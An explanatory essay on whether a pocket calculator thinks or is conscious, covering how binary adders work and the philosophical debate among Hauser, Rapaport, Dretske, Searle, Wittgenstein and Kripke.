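# Can a Calculator Think or Be Conscious?

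## What a calculator does and what the question asks

A pocket calculator is an electronic device that does arithmetic when someone presses its keys. Philosophers of mind use it as a test case for what thinking is, because it is about the simplest machine that people routinely describe with a word for something minds do. They say that it adds. When a person adds, for example to work out her share of a restaurant bill, anyone would say that she is thinking, but hardly anyone says that a calculator thinks.

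Those three opinions cannot all be true as stated. Either the calculator does not add in the sense that the diner does, or adding is not enough for thinking, or the calculator thinks after all. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains a 1991 debate on this puzzle between Larry Hauser, a philosopher, and William Rapaport, a computer scientist. Hauser names his calculator Cal, puts the puzzle as a syllogism and accepts the conclusion that Cal thinks. Rapaport replies that Cal thinks only in a weak and unexciting sense. People who ask whether a calculator thinks usually also ask whether so simple a machine could feel anything at all.

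### Reckoning, clocks and oysters

The idea that reasoning is a kind of arithmetic is much older than electronics. In the fifth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Reason and Science*, Thomas Hobbes declared that reason is "nothing but" reckoning, by which he meant adding and subtracting. He applied this to more than numbers. He wrote that logicians add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and that lawyers add laws to facts to find out whether a private person has acted rightly. He treated multiplication and division as repeated addition and subtraction, which is also how simple calculators usually carry them out.

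Hobbes did not conclude that an adding machine reasons, and his definition implies only that whoever reasons reckons. Showing that a calculator reasons would require the converse, that whatever reckons reasons. Hobbes also meant reckoning with general names, which people have agreed on to mark their thoughts and convey them to others, and he held to this so strictly that he denied reason to children who cannot yet speak.

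Adding machines already existed when he wrote. Wilhelm Schickard invented one in 1623 and Blaise Pascal another in 1642. Pascal's added and subtracted directly, and a user could multiply and divide by repeating those operations, though this was tedious. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz later spent forty years on a machine for all four operations but never got one to work fully. He also devised the image of a mill to argue that no mechanism could explain perception.

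The best-known early form of the worry about where minds stop is in Descartes's *Correspondence*. In a letter to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, dated 23 November 1646, he refused to attribute thought to animals. He granted that they do many things better than people do, but a clock also tells the time better than human judgement can, and he thought that the swallows that come in spring operate like clocks. He held that a body could be shown to contain a thinking soul only by its use of words or other signs that bear on some matter at hand and do not merely express a passion such as fear or hunger. No animal known to him had ever used such a sign.

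Descartes then considered the objection that animals have organs not very different from ours, so some thought may be joined to those organs, though "of a very much less complete kind". He answered that if animals thought as we do, they would have immortal souls as we do. He argued that anyone who grants such a soul to some animals has as much reason to grant it to all of them, and he could not believe that creatures as "imperfect" as oysters and sponges had one.

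The step from some animals to all is the weak one. A dog has a brain and a sponge has no nerve cells, which seems like a reason to treat them differently. But anyone who draws a line there must explain why nerve cells matter, and anyone who draws a line among machines must likewise explain why the difference between them matters. Hauser suggests that the pocket calculator now plays the role the oyster once played in this argument. Some people take its simplicity as grounds for denying mental states to every computer. Others fear that if a calculator has even the one mental ability to add, nothing will keep more capable machines from having the rest. Hauser also finds it ironic that philosophers once denied minds to animals because they lack higher rational abilities, including mathematics, while their successors deny minds to computers because they lack emotion and sense perception, which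 animals have.

### How the machine adds

The adding circuit is small enough to follow by hand. Engineers treat a low voltage on one of its wires as the digit 0 and a high voltage as the digit 1. Numbers are in binary, where the columns from right to left stand for ones, twos, fours and so on, so two is 010 and three is 011.

A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. An adder needs three kinds:

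- An AND gate gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.
- An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1.
- An XOR gate (short for "exclusive or") gives 1 if one input is 1 and the other is 0.

In binary addition, zero and zero make 0, and zero and one make 1 in either order. One and one make two, which is 10 in binary, so you write 0 in the column and carry 1 to the next. An XOR gate gives the digit to write down, and an AND gate gives the digit to carry. An XOR gate and an AND gate that share the same two inputs therefore form a half adder.

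A half adder does only part of column addition because it has no input for a carry from the column to the right. A full adder has this input, and it contains two half adders and an OR gate. One half adder adds the two digits of the column, and the other adds the resulting sum digit to the incoming carry. The OR gate sends a carry to the next column if either half adder produces one.

A row of full adders can add numbers of any length if each adder passes its carry to the one on its left. Three are enough for 2 + 3. No column comes before the ones column, so the carry into it is fixed at 0.

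| Column | Digit of 2 | Digit of 3 | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In binary, two plus three is 010 + 011. In the ones column, 0 and 1 give 1 with no carry. In the twos column, 1 and 1 give 0 and a carry of 1. In the fours column, both digits are 0, so the carry from the twos column makes the sum digit 1. The result is 101, which is five.

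Most pocket calculators instead code each decimal digit separately in four binary digits, because that makes the display easier to drive. They add one decimal digit at a time and apply a correction whenever a total passes nine. For 2 + 3, the only difference is a leading 0.

The rest of the calculator feeds this circuit and displays the result. When someone presses 2, a scanning unit detects the key press and the code for 2 goes into a register, a small temporary store. The plus key puts the code for addition into a second register. When the person presses 3, the code for 2 moves to a third register and the code for 3 takes its place. The equals key starts the addition. The result goes back into the register that feeds the display, where a decoder turns it into the pattern of segments that people see as a 5.

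The simplest circuit for storing a binary digit is a latch, a pair of gates in which the output of each feeds back to an input of the other. This loop holds the latch at 0 or 1 until a new signal changes it. The adder, by contrast, is a feed-forward circuit, which means its signals run from input to output and never return. A clock keeps the steps in order, and in basic models it may run at no more than a few hundred pulses a second.

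That is nearly all a calculator has, and it lacks much that even a simple animal has. The keypad is the closest thing it has to a sense organ, and it registers only key presses. The calculator has no goals. No sum matters to it, and it computes nothing if left alone. It does not learn, because its instructions are in permanent memory and do not change however many sums it does. The register for the pending operation holds the code for "add", but no state of the machine represents the calculator as the thing that is adding. Rapaport similarly says that one cannot reasonably say Cal knows what adding is or what the number one is, and that Cal can neither set its own problems nor interpret its own answers.

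### Four questions

Nobody disputes how a calculator is wired. People disagree about which descriptions that wiring justifies, and they often treat four questions as one: whether a calculator calculates, whether it thinks or has any cognitive function, whether it has experience, and whether it is aware of itself.

To calculate is to do arithmetic. Rapaport distinguishes this from computing in the broad sense, which covers whatever a program can do. Even calculating raises a difficulty, because numbers cannot pass through a wire. The philosopher Robert Cummins gives the usual solution in *Interpretational Semantics*. A machine handles numerals, which are physical states that represent numbers. It is an adding machine if we can interpret its key presses and displays as numbers, and if pressing the keys for any two numbers normally causes it to display their sum. Formally, with *g* for the function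 from key presses to displays and *I* for the interpretation, the condition is that *g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

More than one interpretation can fit the same machine. Suppose an engineer treats high voltages as 0 and low ones as 1. The voltages that represented 2 + 3 = 5 above now represent 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The extra 1 is the fixed carry into the ones column, and the last carry out is the answer's top binary digit. Both readings are correct arithmetic. It is disputed whether a process that allows both is literally addition or only something people can use for adding.

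"Thinking" is a looser word than "calculating". A cognitive function is any process that a mind uses to know things, such as remembering a telephone number, inferring from a wet pavement that it has rained, or calculating. Rapaport distinguishes minimal thinking, which requires at least one mental ability, from maximal thinking, which requires all or most of them. A child adding two numbers thinks in the minimal sense simply because she is adding. She also thinks in something close to the maximal sense, because she can talk, plan, remember and change her mind.

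Arguments about whether a machine thinks often use two further terms, intentionality and functionalism. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has no special connection to intending. A traveller's belief that the train leaves at six is about the train. The printed timetable is about the train too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that marks on paper get this property from people who use them to convey what they have in mind. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes a person wince, complain and nurse the injured part. A functionalist therefore cannot dismiss the calculator for being made of silicon, but may well find that its states do too little to count as mental.

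A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to have a toothache or to taste coffee. A patient under a deep general anaesthetic normally feels nothing, although her heart keeps beating and her brain stem keeps regulating it. Nearly everyone assumes that a calculator also experiences nothing when it adds 2 and 3, and the question is whether they are right.

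Self-awareness is a system's awareness of itself or of its own mental states, which is more than experience. A man in a quarrel may feel angry for some minutes before he notices that he is angry, and the noticing is self-awareness. In everyday speech, people use "conscious" for both the feeling and the noticing, so someone who denies that a calculator is conscious may be denying either.

An answer to one of these questions need not settle another. Most people would say that a newborn baby in pain has experience, though it cannot calculate. Descartes pointed out in his letter to Cavendish that people often walk or eat without thinking at all about what they are doing. In the debate about Cal, Hauser claims that the calculator calculates and therefore thinks, in the ordinary sense of having at least one kind of mental state, but he explicitly does not claim that it is a conscious or unified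 self. Rapaport accepts the minimal claim. He sees no evidence on whether calculating requires subjectivity, but suspects that it does not. Anyone who holds that a process is thinking only if there is something it is like to undergo it can argue that where there is no experience there is no thought. But that premise is about the nature of thinking and needs its own defence, because facts about calculators cannot establish it.

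Each question also allows a graded answer, on which a calculator has a little of what people have a lot of. Rapaport gives such an answer for thinking, placing humans at one end of a spectrum and pocket calculators nearer the other. On an all-or-nothing answer, a calculator either has the property or lacks it. Philosophers disagree over whether consciousness comes in degrees or is all-or-nothing.

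## The argument that a calculator thinks

Hauser presented his argument at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in April 1991, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published it in February 1993. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- Calculating is thinking.
- Cal calculates.
- Therefore Cal thinks.

Cal can also work out percentages and square roots, which Hauser counts as calculating. By "thinking" he means having some mental properties, such as seeing, knowing or wanting. "Calculating is thinking" means that whatever calculates thinks. He does not claim that everything that thinks can calculate. His cat, for example, knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she cannot add.

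The conclusion follows only if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. For example, someone could argue that banks lend money, the side of a river is a bank, and therefore the side of a river lends money. Logicians call this error the fallacy of four terms, because a valid syllogism has three terms and "bank", used in two senses, counts as two.

"Calculates" may also have two meanings. It could mean what the diner does when she works out her share of the bill, which is obviously thinking but which Cal may not do. Or it could mean producing correct answers to sums, which Cal obviously does but which may not require thinking. Hauser therefore spends most of his paper on four features that human calculating has and Cal's may lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity. He tries to show that none of them gives "calculates" a second meaning.

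### Consciousness and other minds

The objection from consciousness is that Cal isn't really calculating unless there is something it is like to be Cal. Hauser answers with what he calls the other-minds reply. Nobody can establish who or what else is conscious, so if we used consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think. We don't seriously doubt that and shouldn't, so we must be deciding on some other basis.

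Hauser bases this reply on a rule he uses throughout. He rejects any criterion of thinking that would imply that people don't think, or that we cannot tell whether they do, in cases where we are confident that they do. He also insists that critics apply the same criterion to people and machines, because critics who reserve a criterion for machines assume what they should prove.

It is reasonable to reject a standard that people fail. *Can Calculators Add?* (2021), a blog post, questions whether any fact makes a calculator's operation addition, but it raises the same doubt about brains, so the doubt cannot count against Cal in particular. Rejecting a standard because nobody can check it is more questionable, since a test for a property may differ from an account of what the property is. Kary and Mahner, in *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?* (2002), give the example of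 acids. Turning litmus paper red is a test for an acid, while being a proton donor is a definition of one and explains why the test works. Vinegar donated protons for centuries before anyone could have checked. Thinking might likewise require consciousness even if nobody could detect consciousness in anyone else.

Hauser's reply does not depend on a bare demand for verification, though. It can start from something we know:

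1. A man knows that his neighbour thinks.
2. If thinking requires consciousness, he can know this only if he can know that she is conscious.
3. He cannot know that she is conscious.
4. So thinking does not require consciousness.

The third step is the weak one here. If the man sees his neighbour hit her thumb with a hammer, he knows she is in pain about as well as he knows she is adding when he hears her work out a bill aloud. She cries out, can describe the pain, and has a nervous system like his. Nobody has comparable evidence about Cal. So a critic can apply the same test of consciousness to the neighbour and the calculator and get different answers, which is all that Hauser's demand for consistency requires.

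The reply does succeed against anyone who thinks that outward evidence has no bearing on consciousness. *Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hauser 1993) argues against one such opponent, Stevan Harnad, who holds that private experience is the only evidence of consciousness and that no behavioural test can make it even probable that something thinks. Kary and Mahner, on the opposite side from Hauser, also reject Harnad's view. They hold that laws connect mental properties to observable ones, so a thing with a mind must differ from a thing without one in some way that people could in principle detect.

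None of this proves the objection from consciousness. Even if we can know that the neighbour is conscious, the critic still has to show that the neighbour's adding counts as calculating only because she is conscious. Rapaport does not think this is true. He regards felt qualities roughly as side effects of how a particular system implements a process, so the same process could occur in another system without them.

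### Autonomy

People often object that computers can only do what we tell them, and so lack the freedom that thinking requires. Hauser replies that if feeling free is our evidence of freedom, we face the other-minds problem again, because nobody can feel anyone else's freedom. If the feeling is not evidence, we can't even be sure of our own freedom, and our claim to think would depend on a doubtful metaphysical doctrine. Hauser is much more confident that he has beliefs than that any such doctrine is true.

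Rapaport adds that if "only do what we tell them" means that a machine's physical make-up limits what it can do, the same is true of us. If it means that machines never surprise us, it is false. For example, on many calculators you can raise a number to higher powers by entering it, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly. The manual often doesn't mention this, but an undocumented feature is hardly evidence of autonomy.

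A more modest kind of autonomy, which needs no metaphysics, is starting tasks of one's own accord. We can see that people do this and that Cal doesn't, so Hauser's rule gives him no grounds to reject it as a test. The test fails anyway, since a pupil who does twenty sums only because the teacher set them has still calculated.

### Meaning

Hauser takes more seriously the objection that Cal's symbols mean something only to the people who use Cal, which the philosopher John Searle made against computers in general. Hauser suspects that Searle's version is the objection from consciousness again. If a person's adding 2 and 9 differs from Cal's only in that the person consciously experiences it, then the appeal to meaning adds nothing to that earlier objection. To make a separate objection, a critic would have to name some publicly observable fact about people that is not true of Cal.

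Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, says that a computer lacks causal connections between its signs and the things they signify. The sight and sound of dogs can prompt a person to think "dog", but nothing like this happens to a computer that stores the word. Hauser replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and roughly what colour is to those who see it. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, wrote books, and it would be absurd to conclude that most of the words in them meant little or nothing to her. Rapaport points out that Keller had causal contact with things through touch. This weakens the example, but Hauser had allowed that some words may need some causal contact to have meaning. He denies only that the contact must be as direct as Dretske's case requires.

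Numerals are a harder case for Dretske, because nobody can perceive the number two and numbers don't cause anything. Hauser thinks a causal theory can require at most that someone who means two by "2" be able to apply the numeral to pairs of things, as in counting. This takes very little perception, since a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit in a mental sum. Hauser argues that if such counting is enough, Cal can mean numbers by its numerals as long as it can count key presses and the repetitions of its own operations.

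Rapaport denies that Cal can count either. He is right about key presses, at least for a basic calculator, where the scanning unit identifies the key and no register keeps a total of the presses. He may be too quick to deny that it counts repeated operations. A machine that multiplies 4 by 3 by adding fours has to stop after three additions. In one simple design, it lowers the entered 3 by one after each addition and stops at zero, so its code for 3 controls how many additions it performs. This is a limited correlation between a numeral and a number of events, all of them inside the machine.

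Rapaport thinks Hauser could make a better argument. Cal links the numerals on its keys and display with numbers, which Rapaport takes to be data structures inside the machine, and it links its operation keys with operations it carries out. He admits that the data structures are arguably numerals as well, but does not think this matters. Anyone who shares Searle's worry would disagree, because linking numerals to more numerals does not explain what makes any of them stand for a number.

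### Unity and the laptop

One objection draws on an old tradition that a mind, unlike a body, has no parts. Rapaport dismisses this as vague and outdated. If thinking is computation, it divides into simple operations that a program puts in sequence, chooses between and repeats. A better version is that an ability counts as mental only if it is connected with enough other mental abilities. This excludes Cal, whose only ability is arithmetic, but not Helen Keller.

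Hauser answers by supposing that he programs his laptop, Sparky, to compute the same arithmetical functions as Cal by the same procedures. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. If those other abilities matter, the critic has to say which ones, how many and, above all, why. Hauser cites Dretske's remark that we don't deny that someone can love because he can't do differential calculus.

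The example shows that either Sparky and Cal both calculate or neither does, so a critic can still say that neither does. Rapaport grants that Sparky calculates but doubts that it thinks in the full sense. He argues that word processing is not a mental ability and that an ordinary computer's programs are unrelated to one another. He imagines an endless software package, "Lotus 1-2-3-∞", in which every program shares its data with every other, and concedes that a computer running it might think.

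Hauser extends the argument from machines to people by claiming that a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand, working through the ones and zeros on paper, and would be calculating by doing so. He considers this possibility enough and doesn't claim that people add the way Cal does. Rapaport agrees. But a clerk could follow the rules for the gates from a sheet of instructions without being told that the digits represent numbers. In a similar case, Rapaport holds that someone who has never learned to add but follows instructions for using a calculator is adding, although she can truthfully say that she doesn't know how. Someone else might say that she has produced a sum without adding.

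### The activity and its product

Two later works develop that second description, though neither discusses Hauser's paper. Preston (2012), in *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, calls computers "replacing-technologies". They produce the results people used to reach by calculating, but no calculating takes place. Kary and Mahner similarly distinguish an activity, which goes on in a thing, from a task, which different things can accomplish by different means. An abacus helps accomplish a task that a person might otherwise do by thinking, but no thinking goes on in it.

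If this is right, Hauser's syllogism does have four terms, because the activity of calculating is thinking but Cal only does the task. Hauser would answer that he compares procedures as well as results, and that Cal goes through steps a person could also go through. Preston replies that the steps differ in kind. A person's complex actions divide into simpler actions that are still about something, whereas a computer's operations divide into purely mechanical ones such as erasing a symbol. But by Hauser's rule, having mechanical parts cannot by itself disqualify anything, because a person's adding also depends on nerve cells whose individual firings aren't about numbers.

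Kary and Mahner define thinking as something that brains do, a criterion that Hauser's rule does not exclude. People meet it, as anyone can check, and Cal does not. Kary and Mahner argue that extending the word to other things without identifying what they essentially share with brains would create minds "by decree". Hauser believes he has identified what Cal and people share, namely a procedure. Kary and Mahner suggest that even the brain's circuits for arithmetic may compute only as part of a larger process in which the person interprets the symbols. On their view, Cal is at most like a detached part of a person who calculates.

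### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport holds that anything executing an algorithm for arithmetic calculates, so he sees no basis for denying that Cal does. In *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993), he therefore treats the four objections as attacks on the other premise, that calculating is thinking. He finds five readings of that premise, because "calculating" could mean arithmetic or computing in general, and "is" could mean that all calculating is thinking, that all thinking is calculating, or that the two are identical.

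| Reading of "calculating is thinking" | Rapaport's verdict | Would it help to show that Cal thinks? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever does arithmetic thinks | True of minimal thinking, false of maximal | Yes |
| Whatever thinks does arithmetic | False | No |
| Whatever computes thinks | False | Yes |
| Whatever thinks computes | True, but open to dispute | No |
| Calculating and thinking are identical | Unacceptable on either meaning of "calculating" | Yes |

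The working assumption of computational cognitive science is that whatever thinks computes, and Rapaport accepts it. It does not help Hauser because, like Hobbes's definition of reason, it does not imply that whatever computes thinks. This leaves Hauser with the claim that whatever does arithmetic thinks.

For minimal thinking, which requires only one mental ability, the claim is true and the argument is sound. Rapaport finds this unsurprising, because Cal does one of the things that count as thinking. Saying so is like saying that a thermostat has beliefs, which he accepts in a very weak sense of "belief".

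A calculator does not think in the maximal sense, which Rapaport roughly equates with passing the Turing test. To pass, a machine has to converse in writing so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Being able to add is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Rapaport thinks the objections from meaning and unity succeed here, because Cal has no theory of arithmetic with which to understand what it does and no other abilities for its adding to connect with. He argues that people who deny that calculators think must be denying the claim about maximal thinking, because nobody would find the weaker one shocking.

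Hauser defended the weak sense as the ordinary one. He quoted Descartes, who described a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and perceives, and a dictionary that lists conceiving, judging, inferring and a dozen other activities under "think". Rapaport objects that a thinker does everything on these lists, while Hauser's argument needs any single activity to be enough for thinking. Rapaport seems right about Descartes, who was describing a kind of thing, but wrong about the dictionary, since someone who is only surmising that it will rain is already thinking.

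### Lake Michigan and a glass of water

Hauser denies that his conclusion is trivial. Searle and Dretske both hold that pocket calculators don't literally add, so they reject even the claim that Cal has one mental ability. Hauser also thinks that Rapaport's maximal sense excludes too much. No cat, dog or chimpanzee can pass the Turing test, so none of them would think in the sense that people do. Searle allows that cats and frogs have minds, though he isn't sure about grasshoppers.

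Hauser's main point is that a word can keep the same meaning when it applies to things in different degrees. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport himself puts people and calculators on a single spectrum of thinking. Hauser argues that "thinks" then has one meaning across the whole spectrum, and Cal just thinks less than people do. He cites Searle's principle that we shouldn't multiply the meanings of a word without need.

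Hauser is probably right that "thinks" has one meaning here. But that doesn't settle whether Cal thinks, because a word with one meaning can still require a minimum ability or amount. A tourist who knows only the French for "thank you" doesn't speak French. Hauser's example of "contains water" works so well because it has almost no minimum. The question is whether "thinks" is more like "contains water" or "speaks French".

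We say that someone is thinking when all she is doing is a single sum, but we say it about people who can do much else, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a calculator thinks. Mary Jane is a better case for Hauser, since most people would grant her some thoughts although she has far fewer abilities than a person. But she still has many more than one, since she can see, remember, want things and look for them.

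### From Cal to a book of tables

Rapaport tests the bottom of the range with a series of ever simpler objects. Cal Jr. can add but not subtract, multiply or divide. MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. MicroCal, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it. He then considers a book of mathematical tables, the text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia.

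Cal Jr. is no great problem for Hauser, because it still has the row of full adders and whatever made Cal's addition count as calculating. MiniCal is harder for him, because a device that does only one sum needs no adder. It could just be a button that lights up a 5, which is electrically the same as a torch. Rapaport admits that intuitions may falter here, but thinks that to be consistent Hauser would have to accept that MiniCal thinks. The blog post *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* (2022) considers a pocket calculator that can only compute 1 + 2 and suggests that we might hesitate to call it a calculator. Hauser could similarly say that adding means giving answers that depend on which numbers come in, and that MiniCal doesn't do this. He would then not have to conclude that it thinks.

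After MiniCal, Rapaport doesn't know what to say. He is tempted to think that the series has crossed a boundary, which he tentatively places between physical devices that run programs and static things such as texts and reference books. He compares the problem with asking whether viruses and crystals are alive.

The proposed boundary explains why a book of tables seems a poor candidate for thinking. The book contains thousands of correct answers and MiniCal has only one, but nothing happens in the book until a reader looks something up. Running a program is therefore different from having many answers. Cal does both, the book only has the answers, and MiniCal only runs a program, if lighting a bulb counts as running one.

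A chip that stores the answer to every one-digit sum and fetches the right one when someone presses the keys would meet both requirements. It runs, and its answers depend on the numbers entered, but it never carries a digit or combines two numbers. Most adults do much the same when they remember that 2 + 3 makes 5. By Hauser's rule, a standard that disqualifies the chip for merely looking up answers would disqualify them as well, at least for small sums.

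## The argument that a calculator does not really add

Hauser and Rapaport disagree about whether calculating is thinking, but both assume that Cal calculates. Fred Dretske rejects that assumption because he thinks that people add with calculators, and that "the calculator adds" is a loose way of saying so. If he is right, the second premise of Hauser's syllogism, that Cal calculates, is false, and there is no need to decide how little a thing can do and still think.

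### Cutting and signing

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, starts by distinguishing what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument does. Sometimes the same verb describes both. A cook cuts bread with a knife, and the knife cuts the bread too. But when a tenant signs a lease with a pen, the pen doesn't sign anything. It leaves a trail of ink, which is a signature only because the tenant meant to bind herself.

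Dretske in effect treats adding as the same kind of act as signing. He argues that a computer only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. The impulses would be information about numbers only if they had some relevance for the computer. A shopper who gets a total wrong pays too much or runs out of money, but a wrong total has no bad consequences for her calculator.

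Dretske's demand for causal connections between signs and things comes from an earlier paper, *Machines and the Mental* (1985). In a passage that appears in Hauser and Rapaport, he asks for "symbol-to-world correlations that confer on these symbols an intrinsic meaning". The mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises and falls with the temperature whether or not anyone has marked a scale on the glass. The calculator's code for 2 correlates with the pressing of a particular key, and that key is connected to the number two only because the manufacturer printed a 2 on it. Hauser replied that a machine able to count its own operations would have all the contact with the world that numerals need.

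A correlation is still not quite a meaning, because a meaningful state can be false. Someone can believe that a train leaves at six when it leaves at five. Frances Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* cites a passage in which Dretske defends the importance of this ability to misrepresent. A damaged calculator that shows 6 for 2 + 3 seems to misrepresent the sum. The 6 is a mistake by the standard of what people want from a calculator, but it is hard to find another standard that it breaks, since the circuit is doing exactly what its damaged wiring makes it do.

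Rapaport considers the suggestion that people do the calculating and Cal is only their tool. Similarly, one might say that only the person and the beads of an abacus together calculate. He rejects the suggestion for Cal because he thinks executing the algorithm is enough. A person using an abacus makes every carry by hand, while the user of a calculator does nothing between pressing the equals key and reading the display. So it would be wrong to say that the user does the work and the calculator only helps. But Dretske can agree that the calculator does all the work and still deny that this work is adding.

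### The room and the wall

In his best-known argument about computers, from 1980, Searle imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up their shapes in the book to find which shapes to pass back, and his answers read like a fluent speaker's. He has run a program for understanding Chinese, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shape, is not enough for semantics, their meaning. Many critics answer that the man is only part of the system and that the whole system understands. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), Rapaport argues instead that the semantics needed for understanding language is itself a kind of symbol manipulation, so a computer can have it.

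An adder produces sums the way the Chinese room produces Chinese, without understanding what the symbols mean. Its gates respond to voltages, and they would respond the same way if the voltages stood for votes in a committee or for nothing.

When Searle devised the Chinese room, he assumed that computers, including calculators, really do manipulate symbols by rules, and denied only that this amounts to understanding. He later decided that this assumption was wrong. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of an address he gave about ten years after the Chinese room, Searle (2002) argues that something is a computer only relative to an observer.

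Searle compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so it can be made only from suitable materials, such as brass or steel. Computers are usually defined only by 0s and 1s and the steps between them. One could therefore be made from cogs, water pipes or an elaborate enough arrangement of cats, mice and cheese, as long as someone could treat its states as 0s and 1s. One psychologist suggested using pigeons trained to peck in the right order. From this Searle infers that being a 0 is not a physical property like mass. A voltage is a 0 only for someone who treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

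Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he says, is running every program. His case doesn't rely on this example, though people often treat it as the whole argument. He expects that a better definition of computation, one that requires causal relations between the states of a program, could exclude the wall. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain, because a physical state would still count as computational only relative to a role that somebody had given it.

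If Searle is right, an engineer who opens a calculator will find voltages that change in a regular way, but no 2, no 3 and no addition. The marks a person makes when she adds on paper are also only ink, but she interprets them as numbers herself.

### An accidental calculator

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine gives the product of 25 and 20. Thomas Raleigh discusses the passage alongside Wittgenstein's other remarks on machines in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*.

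Wittgenstein comments that mathematical signs must also be used "in mufti", meaning in plain clothes, or outside mathematics. For example, people order 500 bricks and wait 500 days. Those uses give "500" its meaning and make working with such signs mathematics instead of a game with marks. The accidental machine has produced the right marks, but nobody set it a problem and nobody will use the result.

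The case that a calculator adds is stronger when it is used in a shop, because people there also use its numerals outside arithmetic. Wittgenstein thinks this practice is essential, but the calculator takes part in it only through the people who use it.

Calculating also involves following a rule, which can be done wrongly. A pupil who writes that 25 × 20 is 450 has made a mistake. She was trying to multiply the numbers correctly, and when her teacher points out the error, she can see it and correct it. Suppose that a calculator shows 450 because of a faulty connection. To call this a mistake, you need to know what the machine ought to have shown, and you can't learn that from its wiring, since the wiring produced 450.

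Wittgenstein pointed out in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people talk as if all of a machine's future movements were already in it, and forget that its parts can bend, break or melt. They are thinking of the machine as a symbol, like a drawing of how it is meant to move. Another of his examples is a pianola, a piano that plays from a perforated paper roll. He examined the claim that the holes in the roll mean the notes they cause. A pianola in bad repair produces hisses and bangs, so the claim has to be limited to pianolas in good condition. But calling a pianola's condition good already assumes what it is supposed to play. Raleigh finds the same difficulty in every attempt to explain meaning by an inner mechanism, including one in the brain.

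Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, argues that these passages from Wittgenstein were never an attack on functionalism, although philosophers from Hilary Putnam and Kripke onward have assumed they were. She holds that Wittgenstein was responding to Alan Turing, whose 1936–7 paper explained computation by describing a human clerk who works step by step and without thought. Wittgenstein later wrote of Turing's machines that they "are humans who calculate". On Floyd's reading, he did not object to handing laborious sums over to machines, but warned against supposing that the machine follows the rule by itself, apart from what people do when they write sums down and check them.

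This makes the contrast with the pupil less sharp than it first looks. The pupil's 450 and the calculator's 450 are wrong by the same standard, which she learned from other people. She can recognise and correct her mistake, whereas somebody has to repair the calculator. That is a large difference, but many people add without checking their work and would not notice a slip, and they have still added. Raleigh thinks that Wittgenstein might have counted a machine as calculating if it took part in the practice as fully as a person does.

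### Plus and quus

In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke turned the problem about rules into a puzzle about addition. He invented an operation called quus. In the version that the philosopher Philip Goff uses in *Can Calculators Add?*, it works like this:

- If both numbers are below 100, *a* quus *b* is *a* + *b*.
- Otherwise, *a* quus *b* is 5.

Quus gives the same answers as plus for numbers below 100, so 2 quus 3 is 5 and 60 quus 30 is 90, but 130 quus 40 is 5. Goff asks us to imagine a calculator that accepts only numbers below 100. Its answers are all correct for both plus and quus, so they can't show which of the two it computes, and Goff concludes that there is no fact about which it is. The same problem arises for a better calculator. If it accepts up to eight digits, we can define a new quus that differs from plus only from 100,000,000 upwards.

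One of Goff's commenters, Alex Popescu, objects that engineers can look inside the machine instead of guessing from the display. This would be a good answer if the machine could reach the limit, because a circuit that gives 5 for all large numbers needs an extra part to detect them. But Goff puts the limit just beyond what the machine can take. No input can trigger the extra part, so a machine that computes quus doesn't need it.

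How the calculator would behave with more columns depends on how someone extends it. If they only add more full adders in the same way, it gives sums. If they also add a size detector, it gives quums, the results of quus. The first extension seems to continue the existing machine and the second to change it, but someone who thought the machine was computing quus from the start would say that the size detector is the next piece of the design.

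Real machines also break. Suppose a twelve-digit calculator shows 5 whenever someone enters a number above a million. It is either a broken adding machine or a working "quadding" machine. The manufacturer can say which one it meant to build, but then the answer comes from a person's intention rather than from the circuit.

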